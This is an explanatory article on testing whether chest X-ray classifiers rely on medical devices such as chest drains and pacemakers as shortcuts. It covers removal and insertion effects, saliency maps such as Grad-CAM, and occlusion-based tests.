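# Occlusion, inpainting and counterfactual tests of whether chest radiograph models use medical devices

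## Devices on chest radiographs and what it means for a model to use them

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that scores a chest X-ray for a finding such as heart failure or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung partly or fully collapse). Many patients in hospital image collections have visible support devices, such as drains, breathing tubes, central lines and pacemakers. Doctors place these devices because of disease, so devices and disease tend to appear in the same images, and a classifier can achieve good accuracy by responding to the devices. Researchers call an image feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself.

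Whether a given classifier uses devices this way is a causal question about what drives the model's output, not about what happens to the patient. Researchers have studied it with heatmaps that mark influential parts of an image, and by editing the image itself. They cover the device, erase it, generate the same radiograph with or without it, insert a device into an image that had none, or remove the disease but leave the device.

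### Chest drains and pacemakers

A chest drain, or chest tube, passes through the chest wall into the space around the lung to let out air (a pneumothorax) or fluid. A built-in stripe blocks X-rays, so the drain appears as a pale line running in from the side of the chest, with a short gap at the first side hole. *Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Gambato, Scotti and colleagues, 2023), a guide for radiologists, describes drains that may be straight, angled or curled at the end like a pig's tail. A drain for air should point up and forward, and a drain for fluid should end low and at the back. A pneumothorax can be much harder to see than the drain, and is sometimes visible only as a fine line where the surface of the lung has come away from the chest wall.

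A pacemaker has two visible parts, a generator and one or more wires. The generator, which holds the battery and circuitry, sits under the skin just below the collarbone and appears as a dense, sharp-edged shape over the upper chest. The wires run from the generator through the veins to the chambers of the heart. Most pacemakers treat a slow heart rhythm, but one type, which paces both ventricles, is meant for severe heart failure, as *Chest radiographs of cardiac devices (Part 1)* explains. A pacemaker is therefore a fair sign that the patient has heart disease, but it doesn't reliably show which kind.

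Drains are strongly associated with pneumothorax. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) collected 3,062 images of patients lying on their backs in a Munich hospital. Tubes were present in 74.9% of the images with a pneumothorax on one side and in 12.7% of those without any. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same split, about 74% against 11%, in a public set of 4,758 images. Some patients without a pneumothorax have drains because doctors also drain fluid, blood and pus. The association also appears in written records. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), "tube" ranked fifth and "pigtail" eighth among the words that best predicted the pneumothorax label.

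### From image to score

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, set out the usual structure of such a classifier. An encoder e turns the image x, a grid of pixel values, into a list of numbers called features. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

f(x) = σ(w · e(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

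Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the total inside the brackets is the logit. During training, the developers show the network many images, each with a label y that is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. They adjust the encoder and weights to reduce the loss −y log f(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − f(x)).

The label applies to the whole image, and the loss does not refer to the edge of the lung, so any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label will lower the loss. Kina and Petersen (2026) write in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that training does not discourage a network from using a feature it can detect if that feature correlates with the label.

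The labels are also unreliable. In the largest public collections, software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* that they may not match what the image shows. Device labels can also be unreliable. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected five images by eye and found a drain in three that an automatic labeller had marked as having none.

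In the Munich data, excluding the few patients with a pneumothorax on both sides, 63% of the images with a chest tube showed a pneumothorax, against 8% of those without. A rule that only checked for a tube would reach an AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Algorithm 1, a prototype network that Rueckel and colleagues tested on these images, reached 0.726. A respectable AUROC is therefore not evidence that a model responds to the lung.

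### Why comparing patients does not settle the matter

One check is to compare accuracy on patients with and without the device. In the study by Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 1 separated pneumothorax from controls with an AUROC of 0.767 when the pneumothorax patients had a tube and 0.601 when they did not. The gap is consistent with the model using the tube as a shortcut, but it compares different people. The size of the air pocket is an unlikely explanation, because it was similar in the two groups (about 40% measured under a centimetre in both). However, patients with tubes may be sicker, have other lines and wires on the chest, or lie rotated on the bed. Rueckel and colleagues name other catheters and accompanying illnesses as possible hidden confounders. In datasets that mix standing and bedridden patients, position also differs, because tubes are more common in images taken lying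 down. A model that did not use the tube but responded to other intensive-care equipment could therefore produce the same gap. A model may also depend heavily on the tube and show no gap, if the images of patients with tubes are harder to read for some other reason.

### Removal effect and insertion effect

What the question calls for is a comparison within one image. Device reliance is the extent to which a model's output changes when only the device in the image changes. Two quantities measure it:

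- **Removal effect** = f(x) − f(x without device), for an image x that contains the device.
- **Insertion effect** = f(x with device) − f(x), for an image x that does not.

The removal and insertion effects are both positive when the device raises the score. They can differ even in a model that treats every drain alike, because the sigmoid that converts the logit to a score flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a drain always adds 2 to the logit. A patient with a drain and a large pneumothorax has a logit of 4 and a score of 0.98; erasing the drain lowers the score to 0.88, a removal effect of 0.10. A healthy patient has a logit of −1 and a score of 0.27; adding a drain raises the score to 0.73, an insertion effect of 0.46. Testers would call this model mildly or severely reliant on drains depending on whether they reported only the removal effect or only the insertion effect. Changes in the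 logit are easier to compare across images because they don't depend on where the score falls on the sigmoid.

The "without device" image is hard to obtain because no hospital has the same radiograph of the same patient at the same moment without the drain. An image taken after a doctor has removed the drain is a poor substitute, since the lung and the patient's position have changed by then. Gambato and colleagues also note that a thickened line may remain along the drain's former path, which readers can mistake for a pneumothorax. Testers therefore have to create the missing image themselves, and they measure the model's response to their edit.

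### Signed change, absolute change and flips

A test on many images needs a summary, and the choice of summary can reverse the conclusion. Take four images with drains, and a model that reports "pneumothorax" when the score is 0.5 or more:

| Image | Score with drain | Score without drain | Removal effect | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | no |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | yes |
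| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | yes |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | no |

The mean signed change is the average of the removal effects. Here it is exactly zero, which would suggest, if reported alone, that the drain makes no difference. The mean absolute change, which ignores the signs of the effects, is 0.20. The flip rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, is 50%.

The signed change shows whether the device raises or lowers scores overall, but effects in opposite directions cancel out. The absolute change includes those effects, but it also includes incidental score changes caused by the editing, so it is almost never zero, even for a model that ignores drains. The flip rate is closest to what a doctor would notice, but it depends on the threshold. At 0.25 instead of 0.5, only image D changes its label and the rate falls to 25%. The flip rate can also miss large effects. If removing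 the drain lowered every score from 0.95 to 0.65, no label would change at either threshold.

### Encoding, use and harm

Papers on shortcuts often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

A model's features encode a device if a second, simple classifier could tell from e(x) whether a drain or pacemaker is present. The model uses the device if its output depends on it. If removing the device changes the features by d, the logit changes by w · d. Encoding requires only that d be recognisable, whereas use requires that w · d differ from zero. For example, a network may have one feature for tubes and another for the edge of the lung, and encode the tube without using it because the tube feature has a weight of zero.

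The remaining claim is that this dependence causes errors. Whether it does depends on the patient population as much as on the model. In a hospital where nearly every patient with a drain has a pneumothorax, a model that responds to drains will often be right. It fails on patients who don't fit this pattern, such as someone with a new pneumothorax and no drain yet.

Jabbour and colleagues tested both whether a network can detect pacemakers and whether a heart failure classifier relies on them. A network trained on fewer than a thousand patients detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97. This shows that networks can easily learn to detect pacemakers from radiographs, but not that a heart failure model retains that information. They then trained a heart failure classifier on data in which pacemakers and heart failure coincided perfectly, and tested it on 111 patients in whom the two were unrelated.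 It did no worse than a classifier trained without the skew, whereas skewing the training data by age, sex or body mass index in the same way did lower accuracy. Only 9% of the patients had pacemakers and the margins of error were wide, so this is weak evidence that the pacemaker skew was harmless. With so few pacemakers, they also could not measure how closely the model's output followed the presence of a pacemaker.

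The harm is easier to demonstrate with drains. Kina and Petersen trained a network on data in which 75% of images with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of images without pneumothorax had none. On test images where drain and disease agreed, the AUROC was 0.995. On images where they disagreed, it was 0.23, far below chance, which means the network usually ranked images with a drain but no pneumothorax above images with pneumothorax but no drain. They then rescaled the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups, and the AUROC became 0.73 on both kinds of test image. Rescaling does not change the encoder, so its features must already have carried information about the disease, which the drain had outweighed in the original score.

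Classifiers that nobody deliberately biased make the same kind of error. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet, a widely used public model. Its AUROC for distinguishing pneumothorax without a tube from controls with one was between 0.483 and 0.593, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. For pneumothorax with a tube against controls without one, it was between 0.801 and 0.875. The errors affect the patients who most need the alert, but showing that the tube itself causes them still requires a test that changes only the tube.

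### Correlate, lookalike and cover

A device can move a score by three different routes, and a removal effect alone does not reveal which one is at work.

A model may use the device as a correlate of the diagnosis. The drain doesn't look like a disease, but it was associated with the pneumothorax label in the training data. Li and colleagues interpret their results this way. Their classifiers, which used frozen features from large pretrained networks, detected up to 96.7% of small pneumothoraces when a tube was present and did no better than chance when it was absent. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between patients, which has the limits described above.

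A model may also mistake a device for disease. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes a network that classified a pacemaker as a lung mass in 74% of trials, all on a single radiograph. Commercial products make similar mistakes. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, a study of British patients, shows a case in which the software marked a pacemaker as abnormal and missed a cancerous nodule in the same image. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a clinical comparison of software with radiologists, the software sometimes mistook catheter material and port needles for nodules. In the cases that *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* presents, however, heart-monitor leads and the wires that close the breastbone after surgery did not mislead the software.

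It can be hard to tell whether a model responds to a device because it accompanies a disease or because it looks like one. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a pneumothorax model whose false positives, judging by heatmaps, centred on the curled tips of drainage catheters. The model may have mistaken the curl for the edge of a collapsed lung, or it may have learned that such catheters accompany pneumothorax. Training on data in which drains and pneumothorax are unrelated should weaken a learned association, but the model might still confuse the two shapes.

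Finally, a device can cover disease. Gambato and colleagues note that the pump of an implanted heart-assist device often blocks the view of part of the lung. *Pacemaker Relocation for Radiation Against Overlapping Lung Cancer* reports a tumour 57 mm across that lay directly behind a pacemaker on the radiograph. In a model that detects tumours, such a pacemaker may lower the score by hiding the tumour and raise it by resembling one, and the two effects can cancel. Whoever erases the pacemaker must also choose what to paint in its place, and the score may fall if they paint clear lung or rise if they paint a tumour. The removal effect then depends on a guess about tissue that the original image does not show.

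## Saliency maps that highlight tubes and pacemakers

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows the estimated importance of each region of an image to a model's output. Researchers can make one without editing the radiograph, so it is often their first check when they suspect that a classifier uses a device. Several groups have published maps that highlight a chest drain. Saliency methods define importance differently, so the strength of this evidence depends on the method used.

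### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the input gradient. For each pixel i, the gradient of the logit s(x)

g_i = ∂s/∂x_i

is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel gets brighter while all the others stay fixed. Software computes every gradient in one backward pass through the network, and researchers usually plot the absolute values. Some use the score f instead of the logit. This multiplies every gradient by f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.02 at 0.98, so the most confident predictions give the faintest maps.

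A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness, while the removal effect measures the effect of erasing a whole object, and the two can differ in either direction. Suppose that brightening one edge of a drain raises the logit and brightening the other edge lowers it by the same amount. The absolute gradients form two bright lines on the map, but erasing the drain changes both edges at once, so the effects cancel and the logit stays the same. Suppose instead that a network adds 2 to the logit when any short stretch of drain is visible, and adds nothing more for the rest of the drain. Dimming any one pixel then has no effect, so the map is dark along the drain, but erasing the whole drain lowers the logit by 2.

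Raw gradients look speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different values. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to N copies of the image and averaging their gradients:

(1/N) Σ_n ∇s(x + ε_n), with each ε_n drawn from a normal distribution.

Each number is then the average sensitivity to a pixel over images close to x. Integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. These products add up to the difference in logit between the blank image and the radiograph. This helps with the second problem above, but it compares the radiograph with a blank image rather than with the same chest without its drain.

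### Grad-CAM

Most heatmaps of pneumothorax classifiers come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works on the last convolutional layer of a network instead of the pixels. By that layer the network has condensed the radiograph into K feature maps. Each is a small grid A^k whose value in row i and column j is high where the k-th pattern is present. Grad-CAM computes

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂s/∂A^k_ij

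L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij),

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight α_k is the average effect on the logit of strengthening pattern k, and L_ij is the weighted total of all the patterns in one cell. The maximum sets negative totals to zero, so a device that lowers the score leaves no mark.

Software then enlarges the grid to cover the radiograph. It usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, as Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023) do in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?* After rescaling, the hottest region looks the same whether the model's score is 0.99 or 0.01.

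Many networks average each feature map over the grid and pass the averages to the final layer. For these networks, α_k equals w_k / Z, where w_k is the final layer's weight for pattern k. Before negative cell totals are set to zero, the totals add up to the logit minus the constant b, so each total is that cell's exact contribution to the logit. However, we can't determine from the total which pattern in the cell was responsible.

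Suppose a cell contains both a drain and the pleural line, the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. If the drain pattern has strength 3 and weight 0.2, and the lung-edge pattern has strength 1 and weight 0.6, each contributes 0.6 and the total is 1.2 (leaving out the division by Z). A network with weights of 0 for the drain pattern and 1.2 for the lung-edge pattern would produce the same total, so the two heatmaps would be identical in that cell.

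One cell of a saliency map often covers both a chest drain and the air around it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) describes Grad-CAM grids of 14 by 14 cells stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide. On a detector 35 to 43 cm across, each cell covers 2.5 to 3 cm. A drain for pneumothorax lies in the same space as the air, and many air pockets in the Munich data measured less than a centimetre. The features in a cell also depend on pixels outside it, because each layer of the network combines neighbouring regions.

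Heat on a pacemaker is somewhat easier to interpret. The generator can fill a whole cell of the saliency map and sits well away from the heart, so heat there is hard to mistake for a response to the heart. But the wires end inside the heart, where heat in a heart failure model's map could come from the wires or the heart's outline.

### Attention maps

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, in each layer, computes attention weights that set how much each patch draws on every other patch. These weights alone are not specific to a diagnosis. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, therefore used a method that links them to the pneumothorax output:

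1. Multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the pneumothorax output with respect to that weight, and set negative products to zero.
2. Merge the several sets of attention weights in each layer by taking their mean or minimum.
3. Add the identity matrix, because every patch also passes its own content forward.
4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.

The final matrix contains one number per patch, which estimates how strongly that patch influenced the output through all the layers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, the map has 14 by 14 cells. This is as coarse as the Grad-CAM grids described above, so a drain and the pleural line can also share a patch.

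### Heatmaps of pneumothorax classifiers

Earlier studies had reported high accuracy in detecting pneumothorax on radiographs shrunk to 224 or 256 pixels across, a size at which its signs are typically invisible. Crosby, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Network output visualization to uncover limitations of deep learning detection*, therefore had reason to suspect that networks were detecting something other than the pneumothorax itself. They trained a standard network, VGG19, on 5,346 radiographs whose diagnoses two radiologists had confirmed, and made Grad-CAM maps. The network reached an AUROC of 0.78, but in 67% of the correctly classified pneumothorax cases, no region of high influence overlapped the pneumothorax.

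This figure measures only overlap between the heatmap and the disease, although it is often read as evidence about chest tubes. A heatmap that misses the pneumothorax could highlight a drain, a printed marker or the opposite lung. Some misses may also come from Grad-CAM rather than the network.

Results from Qiu and colleagues support that last concern. They trained nine networks on the same public pneumothorax images and compared the average heat inside and outside the outlines that experts had drawn around the air. On the 0-to-1 scale, the difference was 0.186 for a network called VGG16 and 0.081 for a mid-sized vision transformer, although the transformer was more accurate (86.2% against 83.7%). For every network, some images had higher average heat outside the pneumothorax than inside it. The networks may rely on different parts of the image, or Grad-CAM may work less well on transformers,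 and the overlap scores don't show which. Like Crosby and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues measured overlap only with the disease.

Wollek and colleagues trained a vision transformer on four public collections and compared its attention-based maps with Grad-CAM maps of the same network. In the abstract, they report that both kinds of map revealed "a strong bias towards pneumothorax tubes". They base this on visual inspection, and they show example images in which the maps highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. The examples don't establish how often this happens. The overlap scores don't either, because they use outlines of the pneumothorax, not of the tubes. On one test set, averaged over thresholds, 16% of the highlighted area in the attention maps lay inside the pneumothorax, compared with 11% for Grad-CAM.

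They also tested whether the highlighted patches mattered to the network by replacing patches, starting with the most strongly highlighted, with pieces of an image that the network had scored at zero. The network's confidence fell faster when the attention map set the order than when Grad-CAM did, averaging 0.04 over the whole process compared with 0.12. This is better evidence than a heatmap alone because it involves changing the image. However, the test pools all the highlighted patches, whether they contain tube, lung edge or both.

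Three radiologists then read 160 radiographs, first with only the model's prediction and then with a heatmap added. Their specificity (the share of healthy images they correctly called healthy) was 84% both with and without the heatmaps. The maps therefore did not reduce false alarms, although Wollek and colleagues had suggested that a doctor who sees heat only on a tube can confidently reject the prediction. The radiologists did say afterwards that the maps had helped them notice the model's focus on chest tubes.

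*Automated Identification of Challenging Samples in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 conference abstract, comes closer to linking heatmaps with errors. Li, Dapamede and colleagues trained a pneumothorax classifier using bias amplification, which adds a variable that absorbs the network's errors on difficult images so that these images stand out. Support devices were more common among confident positive predictions, both correct and false, and were often absent from the pneumothoraces that the network confidently missed. Two radiologists reviewed maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and the group concluded that the model focused more on devices.

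Together, the pattern of errors and the heatmaps are stronger evidence that the network uses devices than either would be alone. However, the abstract gives no figure for how much of the heat fell on devices. The training method also amplifies bias, so it may have produced a network that depends on devices more than an ordinary one would.

Heatmaps of individual errors are easy to overinterpret. *EpistoNet*, a paper on a COVID-19 classifier, attributes one misclassification to the texture of the image or to medical devices and wires, but a heatmap cannot distinguish between these explanations.

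### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues tested whether heatmaps highlight the right structure. They compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a method that slides a patch across the image, covering one square at a time. The test images were 668 radiographs from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The group measured intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the radiologists' outline.

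Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union was 24% below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% below. Overlap was worse for small findings and for long, thin ones. The test set contained only 11 examples of pneumothorax, so the study gives little information about that disease.

One of the ten findings was support devices, which include tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of its saliency map fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90%. A classifier trained to detect devices almost certainly responds to them or to something that accompanies them. So if a tester applied the same method to a pneumothorax classifier and saw no heat on the drain, they would have little reason to conclude that the classifier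 ignored it.

The maps may be more accurate than this result suggests. The radiologists left heart-monitor leads and external stickers out of their outlines, but the network may have learned that images with leads usually contain devices too. If so, some of the apparent misses would be maps that correctly highlight an indirect cue. The low intersection over union for devices, 0.163, also partly reflects the size of the map's cells. A drain 5 mm wide fills only about a fifth of a cell 25 mm wide, so even a perfectly placed row of cells would score around 0.2.

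*Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning* reports a similar problem in a network that checks whether a feeding tube is in the right place. The network's Grad-CAM maps sometimes highlighted text or the edges of the image, which are unrelated to the tube.

Saporta and colleagues note that when a heatmap misses the finding, the model may be using a confounder that the map correctly displays, the model may be sound and the map wrong, or both may be at fault. Overlap scores look the same in all three cases. The only way to tell them apart is to test heatmap methods on models whose dependence is already known.

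### Planted artefacts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and added one artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to a single class of the training images. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

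They judged the heatmaps against an insertion test, which confirmed each network's dependence by adding the artefact to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any artefact or class.

They then compared each network's heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the artefact. The measure was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For hand radiographs with a tag, the similarities were as follows. (Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)

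| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The left column is fairly encouraging, since the maps tended to highlight the tag when it was visible and the network used it. The problem is in the right column, where the maps also highlighted the tag for a network that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more than the reliant network's did (0.76 against 0.71). All the methods were unreliable for the blurred background, even when the tester knew to look for it.

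Drains and pacemakers are more like the tag than the blur, because they are visible and testers already suspect them. False alarms therefore matter more here than the failure to reveal unknown artefacts. A pacemaker generator is among the densest, sharpest-edged objects on a chest radiograph, so a method that responds to strong edges could highlight it even if the model does not use it. This is an inference, since Adebayo and colleagues did not test chest radiographs or real devices.

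They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on an artefact, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3, whether or not people had been warned about possible artefacts. It fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and saw results from a different method, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

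Their evidence on unknown artefacts is less clear. They compared the maps of reliant and normal networks on images without the tag, reasoning that similar maps would give a user no warning. For hand radiographs, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 0.35 is high or low, because maps from separately trained networks often differ anyway. Wollek and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.12 between Grad-CAM maps from different networks of the same design.

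Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) centred their reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, on this objection. In a toy task where they could define a perfect heatmap, that heatmap scored 1.000 on Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known artefacts, but pure noise scored 0.965. They proposed instead training a second classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it relies on an artefact, and reporting that classifier's accuracy. An accuracy of 0.5 means the heatmaps carry no usable information.

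For each artefact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks on simple images of shapes. They trained the second classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second set, it was almost perfect even for artefact-free images from an unrelated class, whose heatmaps would not look suspicious to a person.

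The two papers are compatible, because heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people looking at them do not notice. To extract that information, Cardozo and colleagues needed 140 networks whose dependence on the shortcut they already knew. A hospital checking a purchased pneumothorax classifier has only one network and does not know whether it depends on a shortcut. The result also comes from drawings of simple shapes and may not carry over to radiographs.

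### Labelled features in a drain-biased classifier

One way to avoid mixed Grad-CAM cells is to separate the patterns before drawing the map. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, did this for a pneumothorax classifier. They trained only a final layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing encoder for radiographs. Half of the 1,152 training images came from patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half from patients with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

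They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the encoder's output for each patch as a combination of 64 entries, called features, from a dictionary of 12,288. They kept the 120 features most associated with the pneumothorax label and overlaid each feature's activity on the five radiographs where it was strongest. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each set of overlays and scored it from 0 to 10 without seeing any drain labels.

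Twenty-four features reached the qualifying score of 8 with a prompt about tubes and lines, and 38 did with a broader prompt about cues that were not evidence of pneumothorax. Eighteen features qualified under both prompts. One feature's overlays followed a drain that ran obliquely across the lung. Overlays of other features marked heart-monitor leads near the shoulders, printed text at the top of the image, and a black strip along its lower edge.

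The overlays are more specific than a Grad-CAM cell because each one shows a single pattern. They are evidence that the encoder represents drains, but they are not evidence that the classifier uses them.

To test whether the classifier used the selected features, Fel and colleagues estimated the direction v in which the encoder's output shifts when those features are strong. They then retrained the final layer with a penalty on the logit's dependence on v, which is zero when w · v = 0. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain was 33.3% for the original biased classifier and 56.0% for a final layer trained on balanced data. Penalizing a drain direction estimated from labelled images closed most of this gap. Some versions that penalized sets of several directions based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded 56.0%.

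Suppressing the features changed the classifier's predictions as expected if it had been using drains. However, this involved retraining the classifier, and the reported outcome is accuracy in groups of patients, not the change in one image's score when a feature is switched off. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so a single patient shifts a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The broader list also included leads, text and borders, any of which may account for part of the improvement. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the 600 images from which they estimated the directions.

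### From a highlighted tube to a test

How far a heatmap should change a tester's mind depends on how often the method highlights drains that the model uses and how often it highlights drains that the model ignores. The support-device result suggests that the first rate is roughly 36%, but the pneumothorax studies do not report the second. Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to use or ignore drains, then looks at the heatmap for one radiograph. If the method highlights ignored drains 10% of the time, a highlighted drain raises the probability that the model uses drains from 50% to 78%, and an unhighlighted drain lowers it to 42%. If the method highlights ignored drains 30% of the time, a highlighted drain raises the probability only to 55%, and an unhighlighted drain lowers it to 48%.

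A highlighted tube is therefore a reason to test whether the model depends on it. If the model treats a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax, editing the drain out of the image should lower the pneumothorax score, and a similar edit elsewhere on the chest should not. An unhighlighted tube needs the same test, because the model may still depend on it. Testers should choose images by whether a drain is present, regardless of the heatmap.

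## Covering the device with a mask

The simplest way to take a device out of a radiograph is to paint over it. In occlusion, a tester replaces part of the image with a uniform, blurred or noisy patch and records how the output changes. This requires no image generator and no access to the network's internals, so a hospital can try it on a commercial classifier that returns only a score. For a mask M that is 1 in the covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, and a fill c, the model receives

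x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · c,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The tester then computes the drop s(x) − s(x′) in the logit, or the drop in the score if the logit is unavailable. The mask can be a square that slides over the whole image, or it can follow the outline of the device.

### Sliding a patch over the image

In the sliding version, software covers one square, runs the model, moves the square a fixed number of pixels and repeats. The result is a heatmap of the drops in the model's output. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch moving in 16-pixel steps fits in (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions across and 13 down, so the model runs 169 times, plus once on the original. Halving the step to 8 pixels raises the count to 625. Three-dimensional scans need far more runs. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial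 Intelligence Tool*, slid a block 4 pixels wide through lung CT scans 128 pixels wide in each dimension. That takes 32,768 runs per scan, which was feasible because they had only 20 scans.

A square patch covers much more than a thin device. A straight drain 4 pixels wide that crosses a 32 × 32 pixel patch from top to bottom fills one eighth of it. The rest is lung, rib or perhaps the pleural line. If the radiograph is 40 cm wide, the patch is nearly 6 cm across, so a drop in the score could easily come from covering the pneumothorax rather than the drain.

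Covering the image with a patch can also miss a drain that the model uses. A patch 32 pixels high leaves at least four fifths of a 160-pixel drain visible. If the network needs only a short stretch of drain, its score stays the same wherever the patch is placed, and the map is blank along the drain, as a gradient map would be.

### Covering only the device

The alternative is to outline the device, by hand or with a segmentation network, and cover it all at once. This takes one extra model run per image and measures the response to the whole device instead of to fragments. The outline must be complete, and if a patient has two drains, both must be covered, because a visible stub may be enough to keep the model's score high.

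The tester must still choose a fill and a width for the mask, and both choices can change the answer.

### Black, grey, blurred and noisy fills

No fill is neutral on a radiograph, where brightness has a meaning. Air is dark, and bone and metal are pale. Take a drain with a brightness of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, crossing lung with a brightness of 0.2, in an image whose average is 0.5. If the mask follows the drain exactly, the fills leave the following:

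| Fill | Brightness where the drain was | Difference from the lung beside it |
|---|---|---|
| None (original drain) | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Black | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Mean grey | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Blurred copy of the image | about 0.31 | +0.11 |
| Random noise between 0 and 1 | 0.50 on average, speckled | +0.30 on average |

Filling the mask with mean grey leaves a pale line with 60% of the drain's original contrast, and filling it with black leaves a dark line. A large black patch also resembles a pneumothorax, which appears as a dark area without lung markings. In a pneumothorax test, covering a drain with black could therefore raise the score and hide the model's dependence on the drain. Testers should also check which shade their software paints. Many networks subtract the average brightness from each image, so a fill value of zero produces black if applied before that step and mean grey if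 applied after it.

The blurred figure is based on a Gaussian blur 21 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. It removes most of a thin drain's contrast, but a pacemaker generator 30 pixels across keeps its full brightness in the middle, because the blur there averages only pixels from the generator. Noise covers both devices completely but adds a fine speckle that appears nowhere else in the image.

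Another option is to estimate the covered pixels from their neighbours. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) set each missing pixel to a weighted average of the eight around it, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, software solves all the equations together, and it then adds a little noise. This should join the lung on both sides of a 4-pixel gap quite well, but over a generator it would produce a smooth patch without ribs or vessels.

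### Masks that are too tight or too wide

A tight mask removes the drain's pixels but leaves a drain-shaped hole. Anyone looking at the image can still tell that a drain was there, and a network may be able to as well.

Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask's shape can give away. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used saliency methods to choose which pixels to cover. They then trained a network on the masks alone, without any of the photographs' pixels. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. They explain the result with an identity from information theory:

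I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

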